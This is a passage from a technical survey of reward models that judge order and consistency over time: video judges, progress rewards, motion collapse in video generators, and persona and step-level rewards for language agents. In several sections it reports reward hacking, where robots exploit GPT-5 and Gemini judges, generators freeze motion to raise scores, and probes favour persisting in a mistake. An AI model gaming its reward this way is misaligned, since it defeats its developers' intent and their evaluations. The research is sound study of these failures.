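Nobody appears to have tested the rule directly on people who rate clips of AI behaviour for training. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) describes showing clips side by side as a precaution against the effect, without testing for it. Studies of chatbots give mixed hints. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), a successful suggestion in the final turn counted for more than earlier ones. Users in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational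 Search* (2022), however, seem to have given more weight to the early turns.

The closest evidence from robotics is about when people intervene. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) analysed 876 corrections that people made to a robot arm. A model in which the perceived value of the robot's behaviour declines steadily predicted the moment of intervention more accurately than a model inspired by the rule, in which that value rises to a peak and then drops. This doesn't settle whether the rule applies to judgments of finished runs, because stopping a robot midway is a different task. Some designers already rely on the rule. *Alignment in Time* (2026) describes a controller for language model agents that concentrates computation on repairing the worst moments and on ending well, with evidence from simulations and model runs.

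The effect probably matters little for clips of one or two seconds, but it could matter more for longer runs, and a reward model with memory would not remove it. Early and colleagues point out that the model's hidden state can represent a rater's cognitive biases as well as a real preference about order. If raters forgive an unapproved payment because the run ended pleasantly, the model will learn that bias too.

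## Vision-language judges asked whether actions came in the right order

Human raters are too slow and expensive to watch every run of an agent that practises for millions of steps. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, can score far more footage. The designer describes the task in words, and the model judges how well the images match the description. Whether it can detect steps in the wrong order depends first on which images it receives.

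### From one frame to several

CLIP, an early and widely used vision-language model, has one encoder for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training on captioned pictures makes the vectors of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as a reward:

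reward = (text vector · image vector) / (length of text vector × length of image vector)

The text describes the goal, for example "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the image is the current frame. With one such description per task, a simulated humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. A rater checked 100 runs for each pose and found that the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the run, the criterion for success, in all of them. It never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg.

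A single frame is enough to recognise any of these poses. But the score is a per-step reward, so by the shuffle argument its undiscounted total does not depend on the order of the frames. Rocamonde and colleagues suggested that later versions could encode videos so that the method is not limited to tasks of this kind.

The easiest way to give CLIP a video is to average the vectors of its frames and compare the result with the text, but an average also ignores order. Only a model that receives several frames in sequence can score the same frames differently when their order changes.

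Such a model can still ignore the sequence, though. *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (2025) describes a shortcut called "temporal hacking", in which a model infers the description of a whole video from a few frames, often the first or last. Training captions encourage this because many fit one frame about as well as the whole video. The paper measures how much better a model predicts a caption from all the frames than from one random frame. Models trained on videos where this difference was large attended to more frames and did better on video benchmarks.

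### The same actions in a different order

*ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the models of the time could judge sequences of actions. The dataset has over 4,000 videos from a simulated home, the real world and the game Minecraft, with a step-by-step description of each. The videos are grouped into eight levels, from a single action to a sequence of eight. For each video, the model scores several candidate descriptions, and the highest-scoring one counts as its answer.

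In the *permutation problems*, all candidates contain the same actions. One description has somebody put a fork in a sink, turn on the water and pick up the fork. Another has them pick up the fork, put it in the sink and then turn on the water. Wybitul and colleagues compared three models:

- **CLIP** averaged the vectors of 32 frames, so it was blind to order by construction.
- **ViCLIP**, a smaller model built for video, received eight frames.
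- **GPT-4o**, then one of the strongest general models, received 16 frames, described them, wrote a summary and scored each description against it.

CLIP and ViCLIP barely beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. GPT-4o did better on short sequences, but its score began to fall after four actions and was about half its original level at eight. At that length it had only about two frames per action, so part of the drop may come from missing evidence.

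Judges looked much more capable on the dataset's *general problems*, where the candidates differ in their actions or objects as well as their order. If one description mentions a banana in a drawer and another an apple in a microwave, a judge can choose between them by recognising the objects, without knowing what happened first. CLIP's score on these problems held steady from two actions to eight. A benchmark made up only of general problems would have made a model with no access to order appear able to follow eight-step tasks.

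### Changing one property of a clip

GPT-4o is an old model, but the problem persists. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested *video reward models*, which score generated videos and provide the reward when developers train video generators. The usual benchmarks for these models are built from people's choices between clips from different generators, and such clips differ in almost everything at once. On three of these benchmarks, a program given only the names of the two generators predicted 74–78% of the human choices. It did better than VideoReward, the reward model with the highest average score on IsoVRBench.

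IsoVRBench instead starts from one generated clip and changes a single property, so the construction itself determines which clip is better. It has 1,000 pairs for each of eight changes:

- **Reordered segments:** the clip, about five seconds long, is in six pieces, none of which stays in its original place.
- **Held frames:** 8 to 12 frames each stay on screen until the next, which makes the motion stutter.
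- **Regenerated motion:** new footage fills the gaps between some of the original frames.
- **Edited prompt:** the generator makes the clip again with one attribute of the description changed or removed.
- **Fewer steps:** the generator makes the clip with 8 rounds of noise removal instead of 50.
- **Weaker generator:** three separate changes, each of which uses a weaker generator for the same prompt.

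The last three changes break the single-property rule by design, so that they resemble the older benchmarks. Li, He and colleagues chose the clips with the most motion for the reordered segments, because reordering would be hard to see in a nearly still clip. People compared 45 pairs for each change and picked the intended clip in 347 of 360 cases.

Nine reward models and two general-purpose models took the test. These are some of the results, where guessing would give 50%:

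| Judge | Reordered segments | Held frames | Weaker generator (5B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 64.7% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.1% | 60.8% | 82.6% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 47.7% | 49.5% | 88.2% |
| PickScore | 45.0% | 54.2% | 89.6% |
| People | 100% | 93% | 98% |

VideoReward scored highest on reordered segments, at 60.8%, and six of the nine reward models scored below 50%. Some of the very low scores are partly due to ties, which counted as errors. LiFT, for example, scored 11.9% but gave both clips equal scores in 61% of all pairs in the benchmark. With ties excluded, the nine models scored between 43% and 61% on reordered segments, which is still close to guessing.

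PickScore, the best model in the table at spotting the weaker generator, scores each frame independently, so it can hardly judge order. If it scores a clip and its reordered copy differently, the difference probably reflects which frames it sampled.

Giving the models more frames helped little. Li, He and colleagues varied the number from 4 to as many as 48. Between the smallest number and the largest each model could take, average accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on held frames but only 1.5 on reordered segments. On reordered segments, VideoReward improved to 66.1%, the highest score of any model without special training, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B each lost about six points. Denser sampling makes a repeated frame easier to spot, but the model has to relate frames that are further apart to detect a reordering.

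Scores on five existing benchmarks did not predict which models would detect the reordering, though with only nine models, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Still, scores on TempCompass, which is meant to test understanding of time, correlated closely with the edited-prompt scores but hardly at all with the reordered-segment scores.

### Training on the altered clips

Because the altered clips need no human labels, Li, He and colleagues made 160,000 more pairs and trained two reward models on them. One started from a general vision-language model with two billion parameters and reached 84.9% on reordered segments. The other started from VideoReward and reached 89.5%.

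So a small model can learn to pass this test. But the training and test pairs used the same eight changes, and only the prompts were new. A reordered clip also usually jumps where two pieces meet, so a model could score well by detecting jumps without working out what should have happened first. People may have relied on the jumps too.

Some evidence suggests that the models learned something narrower than an understanding of time. On TemporalBench, where a judge must pick the caption with the correct temporal details, both new models did worse than VideoReward (18.1% and 18.4% against 21.3%). On TempCompass, one roughly matched VideoReward and the other did slightly worse. These benchmarks also test how well a model understands captions, so they don't isolate the understanding of order.

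The training was more useful for judging videos in general. On human preferences from VBench-2.0, the new models agreed with people 60.1% and 63.5% of the time, against 56.3% for VideoReward. On three other sets of human preferences, the model that started without human labels did worse than VideoReward, while the one that built on VideoReward did slightly better on two and worse on the third. People also tended to prefer clips from video generators trained with the new models as their reward over clips from a generator trained with VideoReward. However, the generators' scores for getting motions in the right order fell from 19.9% before this training to 17.7% and 13.8%.

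### What shuffling can show

Researchers can also shuffle a video's frames and check whether a model's answers to questions about the video get worse. Sadhu and Cooper (2026) tested four open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters this way in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?* They asked each question with the frames in order, with the same frames shuffled, and with no frames.

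In 38 of 41 combinations of model, training method and test set, the confidence interval for the advantage of ordered over shuffled frames included zero. The models may still have used order, because the intervals were typically about ten percentage points wide, too wide to rule out a modest effect. A model can also sometimes infer the order of shuffled frames, for example when one frame shows a whole glass and another shows it broken, and some questions don't depend on order.

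Sadhu and Cooper trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about colliding objects, rewarding correct answers. With ordered frames, its accuracy on 105 new questions rose from 37.1% to 41.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. Without any frames, its accuracy rose from 17.1% to 27.6%, so the training had improved something unrelated to watching the video.

Sadhu and Cooper recommend examples in which both orders are plausible and the correct answer changes with the order. The permutation problems in ViSTa come close to this. The two office runs do too, because "pay, approve" doesn't look wrong without knowledge of the rule.

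### Asking how much of a task is done

Robotics researchers have tried to get a time-sensitive reward by asking a model to estimate *progress*, the share of a task completed at each moment. *Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2025) found that this fails if the model receives the frames in order. Because later frames usually show more progress, the model tends to output steadily rising numbers even when the robot is doing badly.

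Their remedy was to shuffle the frames. The model sees the first frame as a reference point, then estimates progress for the others in random order, so it has to rely on their content. The reference is necessary because many actions look equally plausible backwards, such as opening and closing a drawer. Ma and colleagues then compare the ranking of these estimates with the true order of the frames. For n frames without ties, the usual rank correlation (Spearman's) is

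ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

If a model ranks four frames 1, 2, 4, 3, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.8. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1.

Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Then-Act*, turn this correlation into a reward. They train a vision-language model to put shuffled frames from expert videos in order, then keep the model fixed while an agent practises. Every 15 steps, the model ranks the agent's latest frames after they have been shuffled, and the agent's reward is the correlation between that ranking and the true order. An agent that moves towards the goal earns close to 1, while one that undoes its work gets a negative reward.

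They tested the method on three levels of the puzzle game Catrap and one level of the platform game Kirby. The table shows success rates averaged over five training runs.

| Source of the reward | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-Then-Act | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |
| Model without the ranking training | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 without the ranking training | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
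| True success signal at the end of the level | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |

The trained ranker did better than the true success signal on the puzzles, probably because it gives guidance before the agent has finished anything. Results on the harder levels varied a lot between runs.

The reward signal depends on the length of the window. Maksyuta and colleagues made a recording in which the agent repeatedly went forwards and then back. With very short windows, the total reward kept rising although the agent made no overall progress, much as the toy boat kept scoring on one tile. Medium windows handled this better, while long ones gave a signal close to zero. In simulated robot tasks, the ranker also sometimes gave high scores to runs that looked plausible but failed.

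### When the robot learns to please the judge

A judge that does well on recordings may do much worse as a reward, because the agent keeps searching for behaviour that raises the judge's score. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SOLE-R1* with robots that started from random movement and learned only from a model's progress estimates. Mainly because of reward hacking, robots trained with GPT-5 as the judge reached a success rate of at least 50% on only seven of 40 tasks, and those trained with Gemini 3 Pro did so on only five.

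Schroeder and colleagues' own model, SOLE-R1, reached the same level on 24 tasks with only eight billion parameters. At each step it receives the goal, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes out what has changed, then gives a progress score from −100 to 100, which becomes the reward. The previous estimate acts as a very small memory because it can carry some information about events no longer shown in the recent frames.

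Much of the improvement seems to come from training the model on examples of failure. The real videos included segments played backwards, with progress scores that fell as the segment played. In simulated videos, the robot made random movements partway through a good attempt. A version trained only on expert attempts and simple reversals was much easier to fool. The full model's failures more often came from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from. It could still miss brief events, or give partial credit when an object was only near its target.

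GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 are newer than GPT-4.1, but they already have stronger successors. The robot experiments also measure something different from judging order, because a judge that always gets the order right can still fail as a reward if it misreads a grasp.

A judge that estimates progress well can still miss steps taken in the wrong order. If it measures the share of the work completed, it would give 0%, 50% and 100% in both office runs. It would detect the violation only if it treated an unapproved payment as a step backwards.

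### Comparing each moment with what usually comes next

A judge could instead learn how a task normally unfolds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, trained a system called DiTaR on robot videos with written instructions. It learns what a short clip should look like, given the instruction and the five frames before it. If e is the prediction error for the latest clip, the system computes a compatibility score φ and rewards its change over four steps:

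φ = exp(−e), reward at step t = φₜ − φₜ₋₄

The robot also gets a reward for completing the task and a bonus for exploring. On 12 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 94.3%, compared with 56.8% without DiTaR's reward. Removing the five earlier frames slowed learning on the tasks where Li, Wang and colleagues tried it, and the robot made little progress on one of them.

The DiTaR paper tests whether rewards are sensitive to time by altering 16 expert recordings of a real robot and measuring how the rewards change. A reward that responds to the alterations should fall. The test compares DiTaR with two earlier systems that also base their rewards on how predictable a video is.

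| Change to the recording | DiTaR | VIPER | Diffusion Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled chunks | −9.2% | −11.8% | −2.5% |
| Duplicated frames | −26.4% | +5.3% | +6.8% |
| A segment repeated in a loop | −1.0% | +0.7% | +7.4% |
| Drifting backwards | −1.6% | +0.6% | +7.0% |

The increases for duplicated frames are worrying because they suggest that a robot could get more reward by pausing. They probably occur because a still picture is easy to predict. DiTaR avoids this problem, but it detects interrupted motion much better than it detects work being undone. It hardly reacts to loops and backward movement, in which each short stretch looks fairly normal.

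Without discounting, the differences in the reward formula cancel over a run except at its beginning and end. A robot that does something odd in the middle therefore loses reward at that point and gets it back once its movements look normal again. DiTaR's history holds only five frames, so if an approval came before them, the system has no direct record of it when the payment happens.

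## Video generators that learn to stop moving

Most video generators start with random noise and remove it step by step to produce a clip. Developers first train these generators on captioned videos, then tune them to earn a higher reward. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways to do this tuning. In the first, the developer generates several clips for one prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. In the second, the developer collects pairs of clips and trains the generator to favour the better one in each. The third works only if a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. The developer then traces that calculation back through the generator and adjusts its weights directly. All three methods make high-scoring clips more likely, whatever the reason for their scores.

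### Rewards for single pictures

In *Reward-Forcing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a generator that makes a video in chunks, each continuing the previous ones. Their reward came from ImageReward, a model that scores a single picture for its quality and its match with the prompt. They got good results when they scored only the last frame of each video, but when they scored randomly chosen frames instead, the degree of motion dropped by more than 10 percentage points. They suggest this happened because ImageReward mainly scores texture and the match with the prompt and has no information about movement between frames, so its scores can favour static detail over coherent motion.

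This can't be the whole explanation, because ImageReward has no information about movement when it scores the last frame either. How the scored frame is chosen also seems to matter. Suppose the frames of a clip score 7, 8, 9, 8 and 7. A randomly chosen frame scores 7.8 on average, while a frozen clip that repeats the third frame scores 9. An average can never exceed its highest value, so freezing a clip on its best frame never lowers this reward and usually raises it. If only the last frame counts, repeating that frame throughout leaves the score unchanged, so the reward doesn't favor stopping.

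In *GraftOOD*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They tuned a small open generator, Wan2.1-1.3B, on scores from another image model, HPSv3, averaged over the best 30% of frames. They measured motion with Dynamic Degree, a benchmark score based on *optical flow*, the estimated movement of each part of the picture from one frame to the next.

| Tuning algorithm | Image score (HPSv3) | Dynamic Degree |
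|---|---|---|
| None | 4.70 | 48.61 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.67 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.86 |

The more an algorithm raised the image score, the less motion remained. Fu and colleagues call this *motion collapse*. VisionReward, a video evaluator not used in training, also scored the nearly motionless clips much higher than the original ones, so checking against this second evaluator would not have revealed the problem.

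Developers can add a reward for motion. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) reports that training with HPSv3 alone pushed a generator towards static output, and that a motion-quality reward counteracted this. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, however, a reward for optical flow only slowed the decline in motion. Training on the motion-quality score of VideoReward, a model that receives the whole video, also reduced motion.

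Some of the bias toward slow clips comes from human raters. Generators easily make clean slow clips, but their fast ones often have distorted limbs or flicker. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) found that raters therefore tend to choose the slow clip, and a generator trained on their choices produces less motion. Wu and colleagues made both clips in each pair from partly noised copies of the same real video, so that the clips had similar motion, and collected a preference for each short segment. In over 60% of pairs, each clip was better in at least one segment, which a single preference between the whole clips would have hidden. With a third of the labelled data, this method produced much more motion than ordinary preference training and matched its visual quality.

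### The motion ladder

Video editing makes the problem easier to isolate, because the source footage shows how things should move. An instruction to change a walker's clothes should not make the walker stop. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, took finished edits and made three copies of each, all of the same length as the original. For an eight-frame clip, this "motion ladder" would be:

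- **Original:** frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8
- **Hold-2:** frames 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7
- **Hold-4:** frames 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5
- **Frozen:** frame 1 eight times

One test used a composite reward that measured how well an edit followed the instruction, preserved the source and stayed consistent over time. On 120 edits from eight editing systems, the composite scored one of the three motion-suppressed copies highest in 97% of cases. Without the temporal-consistency term, the rate fell to 62%.

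Since three of the four candidates are suppressed copies, random scores would give a rate of 75%. The full composite was much worse than random, and the version without the consistency term was only slightly better. Two learned video rewards, VideoScore and VideoReward, were close to random at 80% and 76%, but VideoReward's separate score for motion quality reached 98%. On a smaller set of edits, Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, rated frozen clips lowest but gave hold-2 clips a slightly higher average than the originals (5.38 against 5.29 out of 7).

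In a study with 25 raters and 500 votes, raters who expressed a preference chose the original over hold-2 96% of the time, over hold-4 98% of the time, and every time over a clip with fabricated motion, in which the first frame moved according to the optical flow of an unrelated video. Excluding ties, the composite agreed with the majority of raters on only 32% of these comparisons.

These votes are consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that raters often choose slow clips. The copies on the ladder contain only frames from the original, so the original's extra motion adds no distortion. People seem to want motion unless it comes with visible errors.

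Li, Gao and colleagues then used the composite to tune an editing system called UniVideo. On clips that already had genuine motion, motion fell by 61% while the measured match with the prompt improved. Across all clips, motion fell by 28%. The 61% figure seems to come from only six clips, judging by a significance test on the same subset, so its exact size is uncertain. On a second system, CogVideoX-2b, the composite increased motion by 19%, but a reward based on VideoScore reduced it by 42% and one based on optical flow reduced it by 88%. Motion collapse therefore depends on the combination of reward and generator. Choosing the highest-scoring of several ordinary outputs did not cause collapse, probably because none of the candidates was as still as the copies on the ladder.

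How hard training pushes for a higher score may also matter. *CoRe* (2026) describes a reward model that keeps learning alongside the generator. The generator's target score was 0.9, but the reward model's scores stayed near 0.55, so training kept pushing the generator to score higher, and Dynamic Degree fell from 68.1 to 56.9. With a relative target, Dynamic Degree stayed at the original generator's level.

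### Why consistency favours stillness

The composite used two measures of consistency. One compares the visual features of neighbouring frames. The other uses optical flow to predict each frame from its neighbour and measures the error.

| Average score | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of neighbouring frames (higher is better) | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
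| Prediction error (lower is better) | 33.20 | 23.39 | 16.08 | 0.03 |

Both measures improve at every step down the ladder, and selecting by either one alone picked a suppressed copy in every case. Both compare frames, so neither is a snapshot evaluator, and shuffling a clip's frames would normally worsen both scores. Because a frozen clip is perfectly consistent, a reward can be sensitive to frame order and still reward the wrong property.

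"Neighbouring frames never differ abruptly" is a safety property, and a clip in which nothing happens cannot violate it. The payment rule, ¬pay W approve, has the same gap, because an agent that idles forever obeys it. To rule out the frozen clip, the reward must also require that something happens, such as the walker reaching the door before the clip ends.

Aoshima, Shinohara and Park (2025), in *Video Consistency Distance*, rewarded generated videos for resembling their first frame and tried to keep this reward from suppressing motion. They weighted frame i of N by (N − i + 1)/N, so that later frames could differ more. They also compared statistical distributions of visual features, which change less than individual pixels when an object moves. Raters found the videos more consistent and their motion more natural, but Dynamic Degree still fell, and the tuned generators had trouble with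 large movements.

### Giving the reward model information about motion

Before changing their reward model, Li, Gao and colleagues checked what information it contained. It was a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters, tuned on human ratings of about 7,700 edits. They trained a simple linear classifier on its internal features. The classifier could distinguish originals from frozen clips with 96.2% accuracy, but it was at chance level (52.9%) for hold-2 and hold-4. Further training on the ladder without any new input also left the detection of hold-2 clips at chance. They then made three changes:

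1. **A frame-difference input.** For each pair of neighbouring frames, the model also receives Δₜ = tanh(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ), where xₜ contains the pixel values of frame t. The function tanh limits large differences. In a frozen clip every difference is zero, and in a hold-2 clip every second one is.
2. **Two kinds of negative example.** The model learns from pairs in which the original edit should win. Some of the losing clips are copies from the ladder. In others, every frame is shifted by up to 6 pixels and rotated by up to 2 degrees at random, which adds plenty of movement but no coherent motion.
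3. **An anchor to earlier quality judgments.** On ordinary edits, training keeps the new scores correlated with those of the model before these changes, so that it doesn't become a mere motion detector.

Removing one component at a time shows what each contributes.

| Version | Prefers original to hold-2 | Rejects random jitter | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
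| No frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| No jitter examples | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| No anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The complete model never ranked a suppressed copy above the original on the 120 test edits. It also ranked the original above copies with three kinds of suppression it had not been trained on: 91% of the time when the middle of the clip was frozen, 95% when the clip was slowed down smoothly, and 100% when the clip had several short freezes. When Li, Gao and colleagues used the model to tune the two editing systems, average motion rose by 1% in one and 9% in the other.

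The composite preferred a suppressed copy 97% of the time, yet its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.55, almost the same as the complete model's 0.57. Comparing a reward with human ratings of ordinary edits therefore does little to reveal this failure. Developers have to test the reward on the kinds of clip that optimisation might produce.

The new reward still has weaknesses. It agreed with people on only 77% of the clips whose motion came from an unrelated video, where the movement is smooth but wrong. Some hold-2 clips also scored very high, though below their originals, so the reward is better for comparing versions of one clip than for setting a pass mark. The tests did not include reordered footage, so they don't show whether the reward model would detect correct movements in the wrong order.

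### More motion is not the goal

Li, Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy. They left the reward model unchanged and added a separate score for how well the edit's motion matched the source. This reduced the rate at which suppressed copies won from 51% to 31%. Matching the source was still a better aim than maximising movement. Human ratings of the 120 edits had a rank correlation of 0.40 with how well the motion matched the source and −0.09 with the amount of motion.

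Fu and colleagues had a similar problem with Dynamic Degree. One of their methods scored 58.26, higher than the original generator, but at least one of its clips showed a basketball player's body deforming, which also counts as optical flow. Their preferred method, GraftOOD, trains the model to imitate videos from other generators, without adding a motion score. These videos replace four of the eight clips in a training group for about one prompt in six. Dynamic Degree recovered from 4.86 to 44.41, while the image score fell from 8.10 to 7.32, still well above its starting value of 4.70. Whole example videos can demonstrate movement that nobody has yet captured in a formula, although someone has to choose good examples.

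### Blending local and global rewards

A single score for a long video can also hide a brief or small error. In *Logo*, Ma, Sharma and colleagues (2026) worked with generators that simulate a camera moving through a static scene, in clips of up to 400 frames. If a door changed shape while the rest of the building stayed correct, the average score over the whole video would barely change.

The LoGo method first reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from the generated frames and divides it into small cubes. It then projects the scene back into each frame and measures the difference in colour and depth. The *global* reward uses the average error over the whole video, while the *local* reward applies each cube's error to the parts of the video that show it. "Local" here means local in space, because the error for one cube can draw on frames far apart in time.

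Training with the local reward alone greatly improved three-dimensional consistency but made the pictures blurrier and greyer. Blurred edges reduce depth errors and greyer colours reduce colour errors, so this was another easy way for the generator to be consistent. The average HPSv3 score fell from 5.09 to 4.47. When Ma, Sharma and colleagues alternated the local reward with rewards for image quality and camera control, the score recovered to 4.94. When they also blended in the global reward, it rose to 5.18, with almost no loss of consistency.

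They also compared several ways to divide up the reward on their hardest camera paths. The table shows how closely the generated frames matched the reconstructed scene, in decibels.

| Reward for consistency | Match with the scene (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 15.3 |
| One score for the whole video | 16.5 |
| A score for each 40-frame window | 17.0 |
| A score for each frame | 17.0 |
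| A score for each cube | 17.8 |

Finer scores helped, even when they applied to single frames, because each one still came from a comparison with the whole scene. Training can apply a score to one frame even when the score depends on other frames. LoGo's score for a frame takes the rest of the video into account, unlike an image model's, which depends only on that frame.

LoGo's blend addresses a different failure from the one the motion-aware reward addresses. A motionless clip would also match its own reconstruction almost perfectly, so LoGo relies on the camera reward to check that the view follows the requested path. Only the camera is supposed to move in LoGo's scenes. In a scene with people, a change in one cube could be an error or someone walking past, and the consistency reward would penalise both.

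## A speaker who must not contradict itself: consistency and promises across a conversation

A conversation, like a long video, can go wrong even when each part looks fine. Suppose the office agent exchanges messages with a supplier for a week. On Monday it writes that the manager has approved the bill and that it will pay on Friday. On Wednesday the supplier asks for a copy of the order, and the agent sends it. On Thursday the supplier asks about the bill, and the agent apologises for the delay and says it is still waiting for the manager's approval. On Friday the supplier asks about a new delivery address, and the agent answers correctly without mentioning payment.

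A rater who sees each message with only its reply could reasonably rate all the replies as good. But Thursday's reply contradicts Monday's, and by the end of Friday the agent has not kept its promise. A reader can find the contradiction by comparing those two replies. But no message shows that the promise was broken, so the reader has to remember that a payment was due and check whether it happened.

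### Three measures of consistency

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, studied language models that play people. Developers use these simulated people to train and test tutoring or counselling systems, but the models often drift out of role. A simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a single reply from the therapist.

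Abdulhai and colleagues define three scores between 0 and 1. Each uses the yes-or-no answers of a judge, another language model (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters).

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of the speaker's lines that fit its persona, the description of the character in its instructions.
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that contradict none of the speaker's earlier lines.
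- **Question-and-answer consistency** tests the speaker with multiple-choice questions about its persona at each point in the conversation. The score is the share of answers that match the persona.

For a speaker with T lines, the line-to-line score is

(1/(T − 1)) × Σₜ minᵢ J(line i, line t)

where t runs from 2 to T, i runs over the lines before t, and J is 1 if the judge finds the two lines consistent and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, a conflict with any earlier line is enough to fail a line.

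Like the office agent's simplest consistency rule, this score penalises honest corrections. Suppose a speaker makes ten statements about the same forged bill. If it calls the bill genuine every time, the nine later statements all agree with the first and the score is 1. If it corrects itself in the fifth statement and then sticks to the truth, six of the nine later statements contradict the first, and the score falls to 3/9, or 0.33.

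In longer conversations, two of the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested gradually lost prompt-to-line consistency but gained line-to-line consistency, which may also be because their errors agreed with one another. In one conversation, a character from Wisconsin who works for a brewery claimed to come from the Pacific Northwest and to work in search and rescue. The later lines elaborated on this invented career without contradicting it. In another, two speakers ended up repeating nearly the same sentence about the parks of Duluth, which made their lines consistent with one another.

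### Training on one line at a time

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters to play a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a therapy patient. The judge compared each line with the persona, and the result became the reward for that turn. The speaker received the whole conversation as input, but the judge received only the persona and the latest line.

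Although the training covered whole conversations, the reward came from a snapshot evaluator with a fixed reference. This works for a persona because it never changes. But if the persona doesn't mention siblings, a patient can talk about a sister in one line and claim to be an only child in the next without losing any reward. The line-to-line measure would catch this, but Abdulhai and colleagues left it out of training because it takes more computation and the models already scored well on it.

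They compared reinforcement learning with two methods that learn from a fixed set of conversations. Supervised fine-tuning imitates those conversations, and KTO also uses labels that mark each line as good or bad. The table gives average prompt-to-line scores in new conversations.

| Method | Chat partner | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
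| KTO | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores by 58.5%, 20.6% and 37.6%. The share of the patient's lines that didn't fit the persona fell from about 34% to 10%. The chat partner did just as well with simple imitation, so the benefit of reinforcement learning is clear only for the other two roles. Reinforcement learning also reduced drift in long conversations. The untrained patient's score fell from 0.74 in ten-line conversations to 0.57 in sixty-line ones, while the trained patient's fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

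The same judge provided the reward and the test scores, so its accuracy matters. Averaged over the three roles, it agreed with people on about 84% of prompt-to-line ratings, 91% of line-to-line ratings and 67% of question-and-answer ratings. People agreed with one another about 73% of the time. These figures come from the paper's tables, but its text gives somewhat lower averages. The judge also made some plain mistakes. In one published example, it explained that a student's question suited the persona and then answered that the question contradicted the persona.

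A consistent character can still be a poor imitation of a person. Another language model rated the trained patient's conversations at only 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes. This matters for a simulated patient, because one who never improves would be an unrealistic test for a therapist.

### A judge that prefers the mistake to its repair

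A reward for coherence can discourage a speaker from correcting its own mistake. Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, found this problem in a 7-billion-parameter language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. They judged its steps with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates the probability that the current step is correct. A probe takes almost no computation to run, so it could supply a reward at every step.

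To test the probes, Kim and colleagues built steps in which coherence and correctness conflict. Suppose a tool returns a fare of €240 and the agent writes down €420.

- **A coherent but wrong step** compares €420 with the traveller's budget.
- **A repair** goes back to €240, which is correct but contradicts what the agent has just written.

Three probes that read *hidden states*, the model's running summary of the text so far, scored at or below chance, ranking the repair above the wrong step no more than half the time. Used as a reward, such a probe would teach an agent to persist in its mistakes. A probe based on *attention*, the pattern of which earlier words the model draws on, scored well above chance.

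According to the paper's main text, both kinds of step in this test follow a history that contains an error, but its appendix puts the coherent, wrong step after a correct history. If the appendix is right, the probes may have reacted partly to the history instead of the step. In a separate test, however, Kim and colleagues changed only one earlier step and kept the final step identical. The hidden-state probes still became much less accurate, while the attention probe lost less accuracy.

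Their remedy, PAIR, starts with a hidden-state probe's score s. A second classifier combines s with attention statistics a:

final score = σ(w · [a, s] + b)

Here w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The second classifier trains on histories with and without errors, so it can learn when to override s. To train agents, Kim and colleagues also added a bonus for steps that score above the average of the run's earlier steps and a penalty for steps that score below it. The table shows success rates on two sets of tool-use tasks.

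| Source of the reward | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
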